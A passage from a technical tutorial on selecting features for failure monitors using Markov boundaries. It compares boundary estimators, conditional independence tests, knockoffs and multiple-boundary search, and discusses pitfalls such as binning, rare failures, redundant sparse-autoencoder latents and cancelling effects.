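With 1,000 cases, 400 features add 0.67σ² to the squared error, while a boundary of 20 features adds 0.02σ². Total squared error falls from 1.67σ² to 1.02σ², a 22% fall in root mean squared error. The added error grows faster than the number of features, reaching 4σ² at 800, because with so few cases per feature the columns correlate by chance and the regression can't separate their effects. The common approximation of σ²/n per extra feature would put the reduction in the first example at 0.38σ², a little over half the true 0.65σ². At 1,000 features and 1,000 cases, the formula no longer applies and ordinary regression has no unique solution. Ridge, the LASSO and the nonlinear models follow other curves, though they lose accuracy for a similar reason.

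### Three estimators on the same problems

Wan and colleagues also estimated the boundary from the data alone. Besides Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB, they ran GES (greedy equivalence search), which looks for the best-scoring causal graph over all the variables, and from that graph they could read off the boundary. In the table, a win means that a model had a lower test error when trained on the estimated boundary than when trained on all the features.

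| Features | Estimator | Boundary features found | Selected features that belong | Wins, Ridge | Wins, TabPFN | Wins, XGBoost | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 33% | 83% | 7% | 1% | 14% | 99% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 49% | 21% | 49% | 99% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43% | 76% | 11% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| 80 | GES | 14% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 80 | Grow-Shrink | 59% | 82% | 59% | 22% | 52% | 100% |
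| 80 | HITON-MB | 29% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 29% | 98% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 99% | 37% | 78% | 100% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 49% | 82% | 58% | 1% | 56% | 99% |

GES ran out of its compute budget first. It completed 77% of runs at 60 features, 9% at 80 and none at 100. Wan and colleagues put the limit for Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB at around 200 features, where the true boundary only starts to help. Their results don't show how sharp that limit is, because both algorithms finished nearly every run at 200 features in about eight seconds and there are no results for more features.

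The paper's conclusion that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full feature set is fair for TabPFN and for GES. It is too harsh on Grow-Shrink, which at 200 features improved Ridge almost every time and XGBoost in more than three quarters of cases.

The smaller problems were also unusually hard for local methods, which rely on most variables having few neighbours. In graphs with up to 100 features, any two variables had a 20% or 40% chance of an arrow between them, so a variable in a 100-feature graph had 20 to 40 parents and children. With 200 or more features, the chance was 4% or less. HITON-MB found only 18% of the boundary at 100 features but 49% at 200, which suggests that the density of the graph hurt it more than the number of candidates did.

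### Why a missing feature costs more than a spare one

Any set that contains the boundary is sufficient, so a spare feature costs only the imprecision of one more weight. For the cost of a missing feature in the linear case, let M be the selected features and O the boundary features left out, with weights $\beta_O$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(X_O^\top\beta_O-\mathbb{E}[X_O^\top\beta_O\mid X_M]\big)^2\Big],$$

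which is the part of the missing features' contribution that the selected features can't reconstruct. The number of cases n does not appear in it.

With a boundary of 20 features and 1,000 cases, one spare feature adds about 0.001σ² to the squared error. Omitting a boundary feature that is unrelated to the others and has a spread of 1 and a weight of 0.2σ adds about 0.04σ², nearly 40 times as much. With 10,000 cases, the error from the spare feature falls to a tenth of its earlier value while the error from the missing one stays the same, so the ratio rises to about 400.

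Leaving out a very weak boundary feature can improve prediction. With 1,000 cases, this happens when the feature's weight is below about 0.03σ, because estimating the weight adds more error than the feature removes. A feature set can therefore predict well without being the exact boundary.

The ratio also depends on the model. Wan and colleagues added and removed features one by one and found that extra features had almost no effect on the LASSO's performance but harmed Ridge's more as the number of features grew. For TabPFN, they estimate that a set must include roughly 80% of the boundary to beat the full table. None of the three estimators reached that on average at any size, which largely explains the TabPFN column above. Standard measures of recovery such as F1 hide the problem because they penalize a missing feature and an extra one equally.

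Spare features also help when a faulty test drops a useful one. If the test drops glare, for example, brightness makes up for part of the loss. An engineer who runs one of these algorithms should therefore set the thresholds so that doubtful features stay in, then prune the list using the classifier itself. HITON-MB has an optional last step that does this pruning.

The percentages may not hold for monitors. All the data were synthetic, and Wan and colleagues name several realistic networks on which the results still need checking. They studied only regression and say that classification may behave differently. They ran every model under one fixed protocol, without tuning it to each data set. None of the experiments involved a classifier built for a person to inspect. At 1,000 features, even the smallest boundaries had about 50 members, too many for a readable monitor.

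### Classification on real data

Aliferis and colleagues ran the comparison closer to a monitor's task, with yes/no targets and real data from medicine, biology, economics, ecology, digit recognition and text classification. They compared HITON-PC, the first half of HITON-MB, with many other selectors, including random forests, stepwise selection and relatives of the LASSO. They then trained support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the selected features and measured AUC on cases not used in the selection. They ran HITON-PC with conditioning sets capped at one to four variables and with two significance thresholds, and in one configuration they chose among these settings by cross-validation.

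The causal methods selected smaller feature sets than the non-causal ones and still predicted well. Each comparison covers only the data sets on which both methods finished within two days of processor time, so the slower methods were not compared on every data set.

This looks more encouraging than the synthetic results, but the two studies measured different things. Aliferis and colleagues regard a support vector machine with all the features as about as accurate as anyone can get in practice, and they looked for a much shorter list that is almost as accurate. Wan and colleagues count a win only if the shorter list is more accurate. They would count ten features that predict almost as well as 200 as a loss, though that would be an excellent result for a readable monitor.

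The studies disagree about spouses. On the real data, the parents and children alone were almost as predictive as the full boundary. On the synthetic data, the full boundary beat the parents and children by 10 to 17 percentage points for Ridge, and by 11 to 21 for TabPFN between 200 and 800 features. The random graphs used for the synthetic data may partly explain the difference. If each pair among 400 variables has a 2% chance of an arrow, a typical variable has about eight parents and children but roughly twenty spouses, so leaving out the spouses removes most of the boundary. Real systems may have fewer or weaker spouses.

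A winning entry in a 2001 data-mining contest supports the same conclusion. Its developers had to predict a drug's effectiveness from 139,351 variables. They kept the 200 with the strongest individual associations and ran a causal search on those. The entry won even though, as Aliferis and colleagues observe, such a filter can discard any spouse that has no other connection to the target.

In principle, knowing a spouse can greatly improve predictions of the target. In an example from Aliferis and colleagues, the target and spouse are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their child is their sum, capped at 1. If the child is 0.8, the target could be anything from 0 to 0.8, but subtracting the spouse from the child gives its exact value. Such cases may well arise in monitoring, because engineers often log readings that respond both to the failure and to some harmless disturbance,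 such as the sensor fault in the glare example. Before dropping the estimated spouses, it is worth training the monitor with and without them and comparing the errors on new cases.

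## Test conditional independence on continuous or rare-event data

Grow-Shrink, IAMB and HITON-MB all depend on tests of whether a feature A is independent of the target Y given other features C. Such a test assumes independence, computes a statistic from the data, and rejects the assumption if the statistic exceeds a threshold. A test is valid if it wrongly rejects independence no more often than a chosen rate, usually 5%. Its power is the probability that it detects a real dependence. An invalid test lets useless features into the monitor, and a test with little power leaves out necessary ones.

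### Counting cases with the G-test

The G-test suits features with only a few possible values. Let $n_{ayc}$ be the number of cases with A = a, Y = y and C = c, and let a missing subscript mean a total over that variable. The statistic is

$$G=2\sum_{a,y,c}n_{ayc}\ln\frac{n_{ayc}\,n_c}{n_{ac}\,n_{yc}},$$

which compares each count with the count $n_{ac}n_{yc}/n_c$ that independence would predict.

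In 1,000 frames of the glare example, the estimators disagree in about 175, of which 102 have no sensor fault and 73 have one. If the fault added no information about failure beyond the disagreement, about 57 of the 102 and 41 of the 73 would be failures. The actual numbers are 86 and 11, and G is 89. Under independence, G roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. For yes/no variables, this distribution has one degree of freedom for each combination of values of C, so two here, and G would exceed 6 only 5% of the time. The observed value is far higher, so the test rejects independence. G is also 2n times the conditional mutual information in natural-log units, so 89 corresponds to the earlier figure of 0.064 bits.

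### When the failures run out

Suppose C consists of ten yes/no features, which divide 5,000 frames into 1,024 groups averaging about five frames each. If 1% of the frames are failures, the 50 failures can fall in at most 50 groups, so at least 974 groups have none. A group without failures adds exactly zero to G, because its frames all have the same outcome regardless of A.

The textbook threshold is still based on all 1,024 degrees of freedom, so it is about 1,100. But G can't exceed 2n times the entropy of the labels, which is 560 for 50 failures in 5,000 frames. The test would therefore fail to reject independence even if A were a perfect copy of the failure label. Another 45,000 normal frames would raise the limit only to about 790. More failures or fewer conditioning features would help. Three conditioning features give eight groups, with about six failures per group.

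The harm comes from how a search algorithm uses this result. Grow-Shrink treats "no dependence found" as "independent" and drops the feature, whereas HITON-MB ignores unreliable conditional tests. Wu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Practical Markov Boundary Learning without Strong Assumptions* (2023) that such errors also lead to further errors. In the glare example, if a method that looks for spouses through the target's children missed the disagreement, it would also miss the sensor fault.

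Some implementations count only the groups that could contribute to G. This lowers the threshold but makes the chi-squared approximation inaccurate. Suppose each failure is in a separate group of five frames, and A is a useless feature that is on half the time. The threshold falls to about 64, but G averages about 72, so the test usually accepts A.

Logistic regression avoids the groups by assuming that each feature shifts the log-odds of failure by a fixed amount. The model here has only eleven weights and an intercept, but the usual p-values become unreliable with many features. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated 500 cases with 200 features. A useless feature had a p-value of 0.05 or less in 17% to 19% of simulations. It had a p-value of 0.001 or less in about 2%, roughly twenty times too often.

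### Partial correlation

For continuous data, the simplest test uses the correlation between A and Y that remains after a linear regression of each on C. With a single conditioning feature, this partial correlation is

$$\rho_{AY\cdot C}=\frac{\rho_{AY}-\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{YC}^2)}}.$$

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the partial correlation between A and Y given C is zero exactly when A and Y are independent given C. Fisher's Z-test multiplies $\operatorname{arctanh}(\hat\rho)$ by $\sqrt{n-k-3}$, where $\hat\rho$ is the estimated partial correlation, n is the number of cases and k is the number of conditioning features, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Each extra conditioning feature reduces the effective sample size by one case, whereas stratifying by an extra binary feature doubles the number of groups. With 1,000 cases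 and ten conditioning features, a partial correlation of about 0.06 is enough to reject independence at the 5% level.

If the data aren't Gaussian, the usual test can miss a real dependence or report a false one. If a camera fails in very dark and very bright scenes, brightness may have no correlation with failure, and the test will miss the dependence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example of the opposite error. A and Y are both pure noise, but C scales the noise in each, as vibration might make two sensors noisier at once. A and Y are independent given C, yet in large samples the usual test rejects independence about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

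### What binning does

Engineers often discretise continuous features to use the G-test. For example, suppose X is a standard normal boundary feature, and the target Y and a redundant feature Z each equal X plus their own independent noise of variance 1. Y and Z have a correlation of 0.50, but they are independent given X.

If X is replaced with a single bit that records whether it is above its median, its exact value still varies within each half of the data and pushes Y and Z up or down together. The correlation between Y and Z within each half is about 0.27, so a little over 100 cases would usually be enough to detect it. Z therefore enters the estimated boundary, and more data only makes the test reject conditional independence more strongly. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, prove that when three mutually dependent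 Gaussian variables have this structure, binning the middle one always leaves the other two conditionally dependent.

Finer bins reduce the problem but leave fewer cases in each bin. The table pools the correlation over bins with equal numbers of cases.

| Bins per feature | Correlation left between Y and Z | Groups when conditioning on three such features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 64 |
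| 10 | 0.04 | 1,000 |

Including Z is a mistake only if the monitor can read the exact value of X. In that case, the engineer should test with the exact value and choose thresholds for the classifier afterwards. If the monitor can read only the bit, Z adds information and belongs in the boundary. Binning A or the target reduces power but does less harm, because it can't create a dependence where there was none.

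When only binned values exist, Sun and colleagues' test assumes that each one came from a hidden Gaussian variable and estimates the correlations between the hidden variables. In the example, X and Y are both above their medians in 37.5% of cases, as are X and Z, while Y and Z are both above theirs in 33.3%. For Gaussian variables, these shares imply correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.50, which give a partial correlation of zero between Y and Z given X. The method reduces every binned variable to two values, even if it had more. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step because it discards information.

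### Tests based on regression and kernels

Shah and Peters replace the linear regressions with any method that predicts well. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) predicts A from C and Y from C, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case to get $R_i$, and tests whether the average product is zero:

$$T=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}.$$

For a yes/no target, the second regression estimates the probability of failure. The test mainly requires the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. This is fairly mild, because each regression can improve slowly as n grows. But suppose the true residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and both regressions are off by 0.1 in the same direction in every case. With 1,000 cases, this moves T by 0.3, which has little effect. With 40,000 cases, if the regressions haven't improved, it moves T by 2, and the test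 wrongly rejects independence about half the time.

The GCM can miss a dependence that changes sign. If a feature raises the risk of failure by day and lowers it equally at night, the average product may be zero. A kernel test looks for dependence in different regions of C. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are, and Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, introduced a test built from them, known as KCI. In the version that He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, analyse, the statistic is

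$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k_C(c_i,c_j)\,\tilde k_A(i,j)\,\tilde k_Y(i,j).$$

For each pair of cases, $k_C$ measures how similar their conditioning features are. The other two terms compare the cases' residuals after regression on C, one term for A and one for Y. In the simplest version, each term is the product of the two cases' residuals. The sum is then large if the residuals of A and Y tend to vary together in the same way among cases with similar C. With sufficiently flexible kernels, the true value of this measure is zero only if A and Y are independent given C.

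He et al. trace the test's practical failures to the regressions. If both regressions miss the same effect of C, their errors vary together and look like a direct link between A and Y. In one of their experiments, the test wrongly rejected independence 21% of the time when the regressions and the kernel on C used the same parts of C, and 10% when they used different parts. Choosing the kernel on C to maximize the test's power can make this worse, because it may favor a kernel that detects the regression errors. Fitting the regressions on separate data doesn't solve the problem.

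In the experiments in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026), all the methods controlled false rejections when given the true conditional models, but several lost error control or power when they had to learn those models. When failures are rare, there are few failures for fitting the regression of Y on C, and using a kernel test doesn't avoid that problem.

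### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters prove that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. At any sample size, if a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which A and Y are independent given C, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given C. It therefore detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

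He and colleagues illustrate the reason with an artificial case. Let A and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. A and Y are strongly correlated, and C looks irrelevant unless someone checks that digit. Yet A and Y are independent given C, because C contains the digit. The proof similarly takes any distribution in which A and Y are dependent given C and hides a copy of A in the far digits of C. The resulting data look almost the same but are conditionally independent. A test that detects dependence in the original data must therefore wrongly reject conditional independence in some version of the altered data.

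Only C has to be continuous for the result to hold. If C has a few values, as in the glare example, an engineer can run an ordinary independence test within each group and combine the results. A permutation test, which shuffles A among the cases in each group, is valid even when the groups are small. Rounding a continuous sensor reading to four decimal places doesn't help much, because most values will still occur only once.

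A practitioner with continuous C therefore has to rule out some distributions in advance. Using the GCM means assuming that the regressions can learn how A and the failure probability vary with C. That is reasonable when both change smoothly, and the practitioner can at least compare regression methods on held-out data. Another option is to assume that the distribution of A given C is known, as knockoffs do.

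### Latents that are usually zero

SAE latents are a poor fit for these tests because most of them are exactly zero on most inputs and vary continuously on the rest. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a network component's output instead of reconstructing its input. In one layer of a small language model, no ordinary latent was active on more than 10% of tokens (the word pieces the model reads), and many were active far less often.

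If a latent is active on 1% of 5,000 cases, and 1% of the cases are failures, the two will coincide in half a case on average if they are independent. A latent that multiplies the failure rate by ten would be active on about five failures. Five would look convincing if only one latent were tested, but among 32,768 latents with the same activation rate and no relation to failure, about five of them would match or exceed that count by chance.

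Zeros also disrupt the choice of kernel width. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between pairs of cases. If a latent is zero on more than about 71% of cases, more than half of all pairs have a distance of zero, so the rule sets the width to zero. Partial correlation can still be computed, but a few strong activations can dominate it.

On/off coding records whether a latent is active but not how strongly. It makes counting possible and keeps all the information about the inactive cases. How much the lost information matters depends on how the active values are distributed. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of inputs. If its active values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the on/off version accounts for 96% of its variance. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and a few strong ones, it accounts for only 47%. Losing the rest can cause redundant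 latents to be included in the boundary, just as binning X caused Z to be included.

A threshold at zero also treats weak activations like strong ones, although they may mean different things. Quirke and colleagues show a latent that is strongly active on documentation inside Python code but weakly active on a mixture of unrelated text. A higher threshold would remove much of that mixture, along with any information it carried. Quirke and colleagues also trained transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to label, but the reconstruction was worse, and some latents with no clear meaning were active on more than half of all tokens. They suspect that these latents carried the information that weak activations would otherwise have carried.

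### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the errors of a whole selection instead of testing features one at a time. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same relationships with the other features but no information of its own about the target. Candès and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ for every feature $X_j$ without looking at the labels, so that swapping any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all of them unchanged.
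2. Train one model, such as a LASSO, on the features and knockoffs together.
3. Score each feature by $W_j=|b_j|-|\tilde b_j|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Keep the features with $W_j\ge\tau$, where τ is the smallest positive threshold t that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

If a feature adds nothing once the model has all the others, comparing it with its knockoff is as likely to give a negative score as a positive one. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have large positive scores. For q = 0.1, a threshold t is just acceptable if 40 scores are above t and three are below −t, because (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1.

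The method guarantees that the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected, is at most q for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the target. It doesn't limit how many useful features are missed. A feature counts as useless here if it isn't strongly relevant, so exact copies of a boundary feature are all useless.

The numerator is never less than 1, so the method must select at least 1/q features or none at all, which is awkward for readable monitors. With q = 0.1, it returns either no features or at least ten. For it to return just the three boundary features of the glare example, the engineer would have to accept a q of at least one third.

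Knockoffs also have to differ from the originals. As *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) points out, exact copies satisfy the swapping condition, but every score is then zero and the method finds nothing. For Gaussian features with mean zero and covariance Σ, Candès and colleagues draw knockoffs from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } X-X\Sigma^{-1}D,\qquad \text{covariance } 2D-D\Sigma^{-1}D,$$

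where D is a diagonal matrix that controls how different each knockoff is from its original. If two features with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.9 and the same entry in D, that entry can be at most 0.2. Each feature then has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own knockoff, which makes it hard for the model to tell them apart.

The guarantee requires knowing the exact distribution of the features. This is sometimes realistic in monitoring, because a simulator may draw its conditions from a known distribution, and unlabelled frames are usually plentiful even when failures are rare. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that using an estimated distribution inflates the false discovery rate in proportion to the errors in each feature's distribution given the others. *ARK* (2023) reports good error control in simulations with an estimated distribution and a target of 20%.

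SAE latents are a harder case because they are usually exactly zero. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select latents that predict the sentiment of 4,096 movie-review sentences. From 32,768 latents in a small language model, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and knockoffs then selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. But Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero. Swapping a latent for its knockoff therefore changes the joint distribution, and the 10% guarantee doesn't carry over. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlations, but knockoffs can miss useful features, especially when several latents carry similar information. Filtering by average activation is also risky for rare failures, because it can discard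 a latent that is active only during failures.

Candès and colleagues' conditional randomisation test is better suited to checking a short list of features. It replaces one feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features, recalculates the feature's importance and repeats this K times. The p-value is (1 + n) / (K + 1), where n is the number of repetitions in which the importance is at least as high as with the original values. The test has no minimum number of features, but a p-value as low as 0.001 requires at least 999 repetitions, so checking five features could mean training about 5,000 models.

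Like knockoffs, this test needs the distribution of the features but keeps the labels fixed, so its validity doesn't depend on the number of failures, though its power does. To save computing time, an engineer can keep every failure but only a sample of the normal frames. This doesn't change the boundary, but the artificial values must then come from the feature distribution of the reduced data, where failures are more common.

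## Check for redundancy and other failures of faithfulness

Some mistakes in a selected feature set come from the monitored system itself, so better data and better tests do not prevent them. Features in the system may duplicate each other, matter only in combination, offset each other, or be fully determined by other features. The faithfulness assumption excludes all of these patterns, but there are good reasons to expect them inside a neural network.

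### Copies

If the brightness reading in the glare example always equals glare, there are two Markov boundaries, {G, D, S} and {B, D, S}, as with the duplicate log of glare described earlier. A procedure that tests each feature given all the others then discards both G and B. Grow-Shrink keeps one of them because it never adds the second once it has the first, but which one it keeps depends only on the order of the features.

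Two sets of features $A_1$ and $A_2$ are information equivalent if

$$Y\perp A_1\mid A_2\quad\text{and}\quad Y\perp A_2\mid A_1.$$

Two features can be equivalent for predicting an outcome even when neither determines the other. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* constructs an example in which two such genes carry the same information about a trait. Similarly, suppose glare can be absent, weak or strong, and weak and strong glare raise the chance of failure equally. Brightness is low without glare and randomly medium or high with glare of either strength. Neither the glare level nor the brightness reading determines the other, but both show whether there is any glare, which is all that matters for predicting failure. No amount of data would show that one predicts failure better than the other.

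Since neither copy is strongly relevant, *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) classifies features differently. A feature is indispensable if it belongs to every solution and replaceable if it belongs to some but not all. It is redundant if it is informative in some context but belongs to no solution, and irrelevant if it is never informative. When brightness equals glare, D and S are indispensable, and G and B are replaceable. In the original example, where brightness is a noisy reading, B is redundant.

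The design of language models makes near-copies likely. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A signal added at layer 10 remains at layer 11 unless something overwrites it. An engineer who collects candidate latents from ten layers may therefore find ten versions of the same concept.

When features are near-copies, it may be impossible to identify the boundary from the available data, even if it is unique. If brightness differs from glare in 1% of frames, only glare belongs to the boundary. But glare adds only about 0.002 bits once the monitor reads B, D and S, and detecting that reliably would take several thousand frames.

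Two feature sets can give similar accuracy without being equivalent. In the original glare example, {G, D} provides 0.270 bits and {D, S} provides 0.273, but the three features together provide 0.317 bits, so monitors that use the two sets aren't interchangeable. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos check for this by fitting a model on each set and another on their union. If the model fitted on the union predicts better than either of the others, the sets are not equivalent.

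With little data, this check seldom detects the improvement and so classifies too many sets as equivalent. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos therefore recommend comparing the two models' performance first, and using a relatively high significance level so that the tests reject equivalence more readily. Without such precautions, they sometimes found an extremely high number of sets that weren't really equivalent. An engineer with only 50 recorded failures has the same problem, and should treat a finding of no difference as weak evidence.

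### Search for every boundary

TIE*, the algorithm that Statnikov and colleagues develop, looks for all the boundaries instead of stopping at one:

1. Run an ordinary boundary algorithm on all the features and record the result.
2. Remove some of the features in the boundaries found so far, and run the algorithm again.
3. If the new set predicts as well as the original, record it as another boundary.
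4. Repeat with other removals until there are none left to try.

When brightness equals glare, the first run might return {G, D, S}, which has 0.317 bits. Removing G gives {B, D, S}, which has the same score, so TIE* records it. Removing S gives {G, D}, with only 0.270 bits, and removing D gives {G}, with 0.106 bits, so TIE* rejects both. Removing G and B together gives {D, S}, which it also rejects, so the search ends with two boundaries, {G, D, S} and {B, D, S}.

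Iterative removal, a simpler approach, deletes the entire first boundary before searching again. Here that would leave only brightness, so the search would never find {B, D, S}. In a simulation with 72 true boundaries, *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* reports that iterative removal found only one, because all the boundaries shared a feature. TIE* found all 72, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000.

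The same paper used artificial data that imitated real gene-expression measurements to test whether multiple boundaries disappear in large samples. The number of equally predictive sets fell at first as samples grew, but stayed between 160 and 644 for all samples from 4,500 to 30,000 cases. Many of the sets TIE* returned were larger than necessary, but 53 to 279 remained after excluding every set that contained another returned set. Small samples therefore explain only part of the multiplicity.

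The paper's tests on real data used six pairs of cancer data sets, with the two sets in each pair coming from different laboratories or measuring platforms. The algorithms selected genes on one set, and the researchers tested the resulting classifiers on the other. TIE* matched the best average AUC in five of the six tests and fell short by less than 0.009 in the sixth. None of the eight competing methods matched the best average in more than two. Their AUC was also 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the new data than expected, while TIE* showed no such drop on average. Different gene lists from the same data can therefore all be reliable predictors. Statnikov and colleagues later compared TIE* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from several fields.

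Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found far fewer alternatives on 11 public data sets with 46 to 970 features and about 2,000 to 60,000 cases. Their method extends a forward-backward search. Each time the search could add a feature, it also explores what it would have added without that feature. Seven data sets had only one solution. The other four had 1, 2, 12 and 19 additional solutions, and TIE* returned the same sets except for one extra. On held-out data, 28 of these 34 additional sets passed a test of equal performance, and the rest were almost as accurate. Their method needed about half as many independence tests as TIE*.

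Neither set of experiments used activations, so they don't show how many boundaries to expect inside a network. The number can be large. If a boundary has ten features and each has one exact copy, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boundaries. With two copies of each, there are 59,049. An inspector can't use a list that long, but a short description may be enough. The two boundaries in the glare example can be described as "D, S, and either G or B". Borboudakis and Tsamardinos draw such descriptions as graphs in which every path from start to finish gives one solution.

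The alternatives can also show how much a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* extracts all the boundaries with TIE* and reports ranges of estimated causal effects instead of relying on a single boundary.

### Combinations that no single feature reveals

Suppose a language model should answer in the language of the question. Half the questions are in French and half in English, and the model answers 2% of each in the wrong language. One latent shows the language of the question and another the language of the answer. The failure rate is 2% for either value of each latent alone, but together they reveal every failure, because the model has failed exactly when they differ. The target is therefore the exclusive-or of the two latents.

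As with the two switches described earlier, composition fails and a greedy search adds neither latent. Comparing the accuracy of different feature sets can also miss the problem. In an example from Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, the target is "yes" if W is on or if X and Y differ. A model that uses X and W makes the same predictions as one that uses Y and W, but a model that uses all three is more accurate.

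Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, replace faithfulness with an assumption that allows such patterns. Ordinary adjacency faithfulness says that two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever else is known. Their 2-adjacency faithfulness also accepts a dependence that appears only in combination with one other member of the Markov blanket. They then modify the growing phase of Grow-Shrink. If S is the current set, the algorithm adds a feature X when either

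$$Y\not\perp X\mid S\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y\not\perp X\mid S\cup\{Z\}\ \text{for some other feature } Z.$$

In the language example, the algorithm adds the answer's language because it becomes informative once the test also conditions on the question's language. The question's language then becomes informative by itself, so the algorithm adds it next. The shrinking phase doesn't change, because each latent remains useful while the other is in the set.

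Marx and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the boundary if the tests are correct, the causal Markov condition holds and a further assumption makes spouses detectable. They also assume that no two variables share an unmeasured common cause, which is doubtful if the candidates are a small sample of a network's activations. The algorithm can still miss a pattern that is detectable only when three features are considered together, such as a failure that occurs when an odd number of three switches are on.

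Testing every pair takes little compute for a short list of signals. Sixty candidates require at most 3,540 pair tests in each pass, but 32,768 latents require more than a billion. At a significance level of 5%, even the shorter list would produce about 177 false alarms if none of the features mattered, so the threshold has to be much stricter. With thousands of latents, it is more realistic to test pairs that an engineer has reason to compare, such as the requested language and the language of the answer.

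There is little evidence on how often monitors need such combinations. Marx and colleagues cite currency-exchange data with strong three-way interactions and say that nobody knows how often larger patterns occur. A later layer of a neural network can compute the mismatch between two signals, in which case that single activation may be enough for the monitor. But the network learns to compute what helps its task, which may not include the mismatch that signals its failure.

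An exclusive-or of two independent switches completely hides one switch's effect only if the other happens to be on exactly half the time. If the other is on 60% of the time, the failure rate is 40% or 60%, depending on the first switch, and about 200 cases would usually reveal the difference. If it is on 51% of the time, the difference shrinks to two percentage points, and detecting it takes nearly 20,000 cases.

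### Paths that cancel

Cancellation occurs when a feature affects the target in two ways that offset each other. For example, suppose turbulence makes a vision system more likely to fail, but also tends to activate an image stabiliser that prevents failures. The stabiliser runs in 20% of calm frames and 80% of turbulent ones.

| Conditions | Failure rate, stabiliser off | Failure rate, stabiliser on | Overall failure rate |
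|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Turbulent | 25% | 5% | 9% |

A filter that scores features one at a time will discard turbulence, since the failure rate is 9% with or without it. A forward search does better if the stabiliser's state is among the candidate features. That state is informative on its own, and once it is in the set, turbulence becomes informative too.

The selected set can therefore be correct even when the causal graph is wrong. Turbulence is independent of failure until the stabiliser's state is known, as the sensor fault was in the glare example, so an algorithm would probably label turbulence a spouse although it is a direct cause. Marx and colleagues explain that the data can't reveal this mistake in a system of three variables, because another graph implies the same independences. A cancellation along a longer path is sometimes detectable. For example, if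 the stabiliser affected failures only by making the image sharper, a search over pairs that included image sharpness might detect the cancellation.

If the monitor can't read the stabiliser's state, turbulence carries no information and doesn't belong in the boundary. The monitor then works only while the stabiliser does, because if the stabiliser breaks, the failure rate in turbulence rises from 9% to 25% and none of the monitor's features reflect the change. Engineers can look for such cases by listing every mechanism that compensates for a disturbance, logging its state, and testing the disturbance with the mechanism on and off.

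Effects with arbitrary strengths are unlikely to cancel exactly, but control systems are designed to cancel disturbances. A perfect thermostat would make the indoor temperature independent of the weather. The better a controller offsets a disturbance, the harder it is to see in the data that the disturbance matters.

Neural networks show a related effect called self-repair. In experiments between 2022 and 2024, when researchers switched off individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), later components often changed their output to compensate. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied between inputs. These experiments used models that are now old, so the amount of self-repair in current models may differ.

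Self-repair is only indirect evidence for cancellation. In the turbulence example, both paths operate during normal use and mask each other's effects in ordinary data. In self-repair, the compensation may begin only after someone intervenes, so an independence test on normal inputs could still give the right answer. But an engineer who switches off a component and sees little change in the failure rate may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing. To check for this, the engineer can repeat the experiment with the later activations held at their normal values. If the effect is much larger, later components had been compensating.

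### Near-violations

Dependences too weak to detect cause more trouble than exact cancellation. A distribution is λ-strong faithful if every dependence that the causal graph implies has a partial correlation above λ in absolute value:

$$|\rho(X_a,X_b\mid X_S)|>\lambda\quad\text{whenever } S \text{ does not d-separate } X_a \text{ and } X_b.$$

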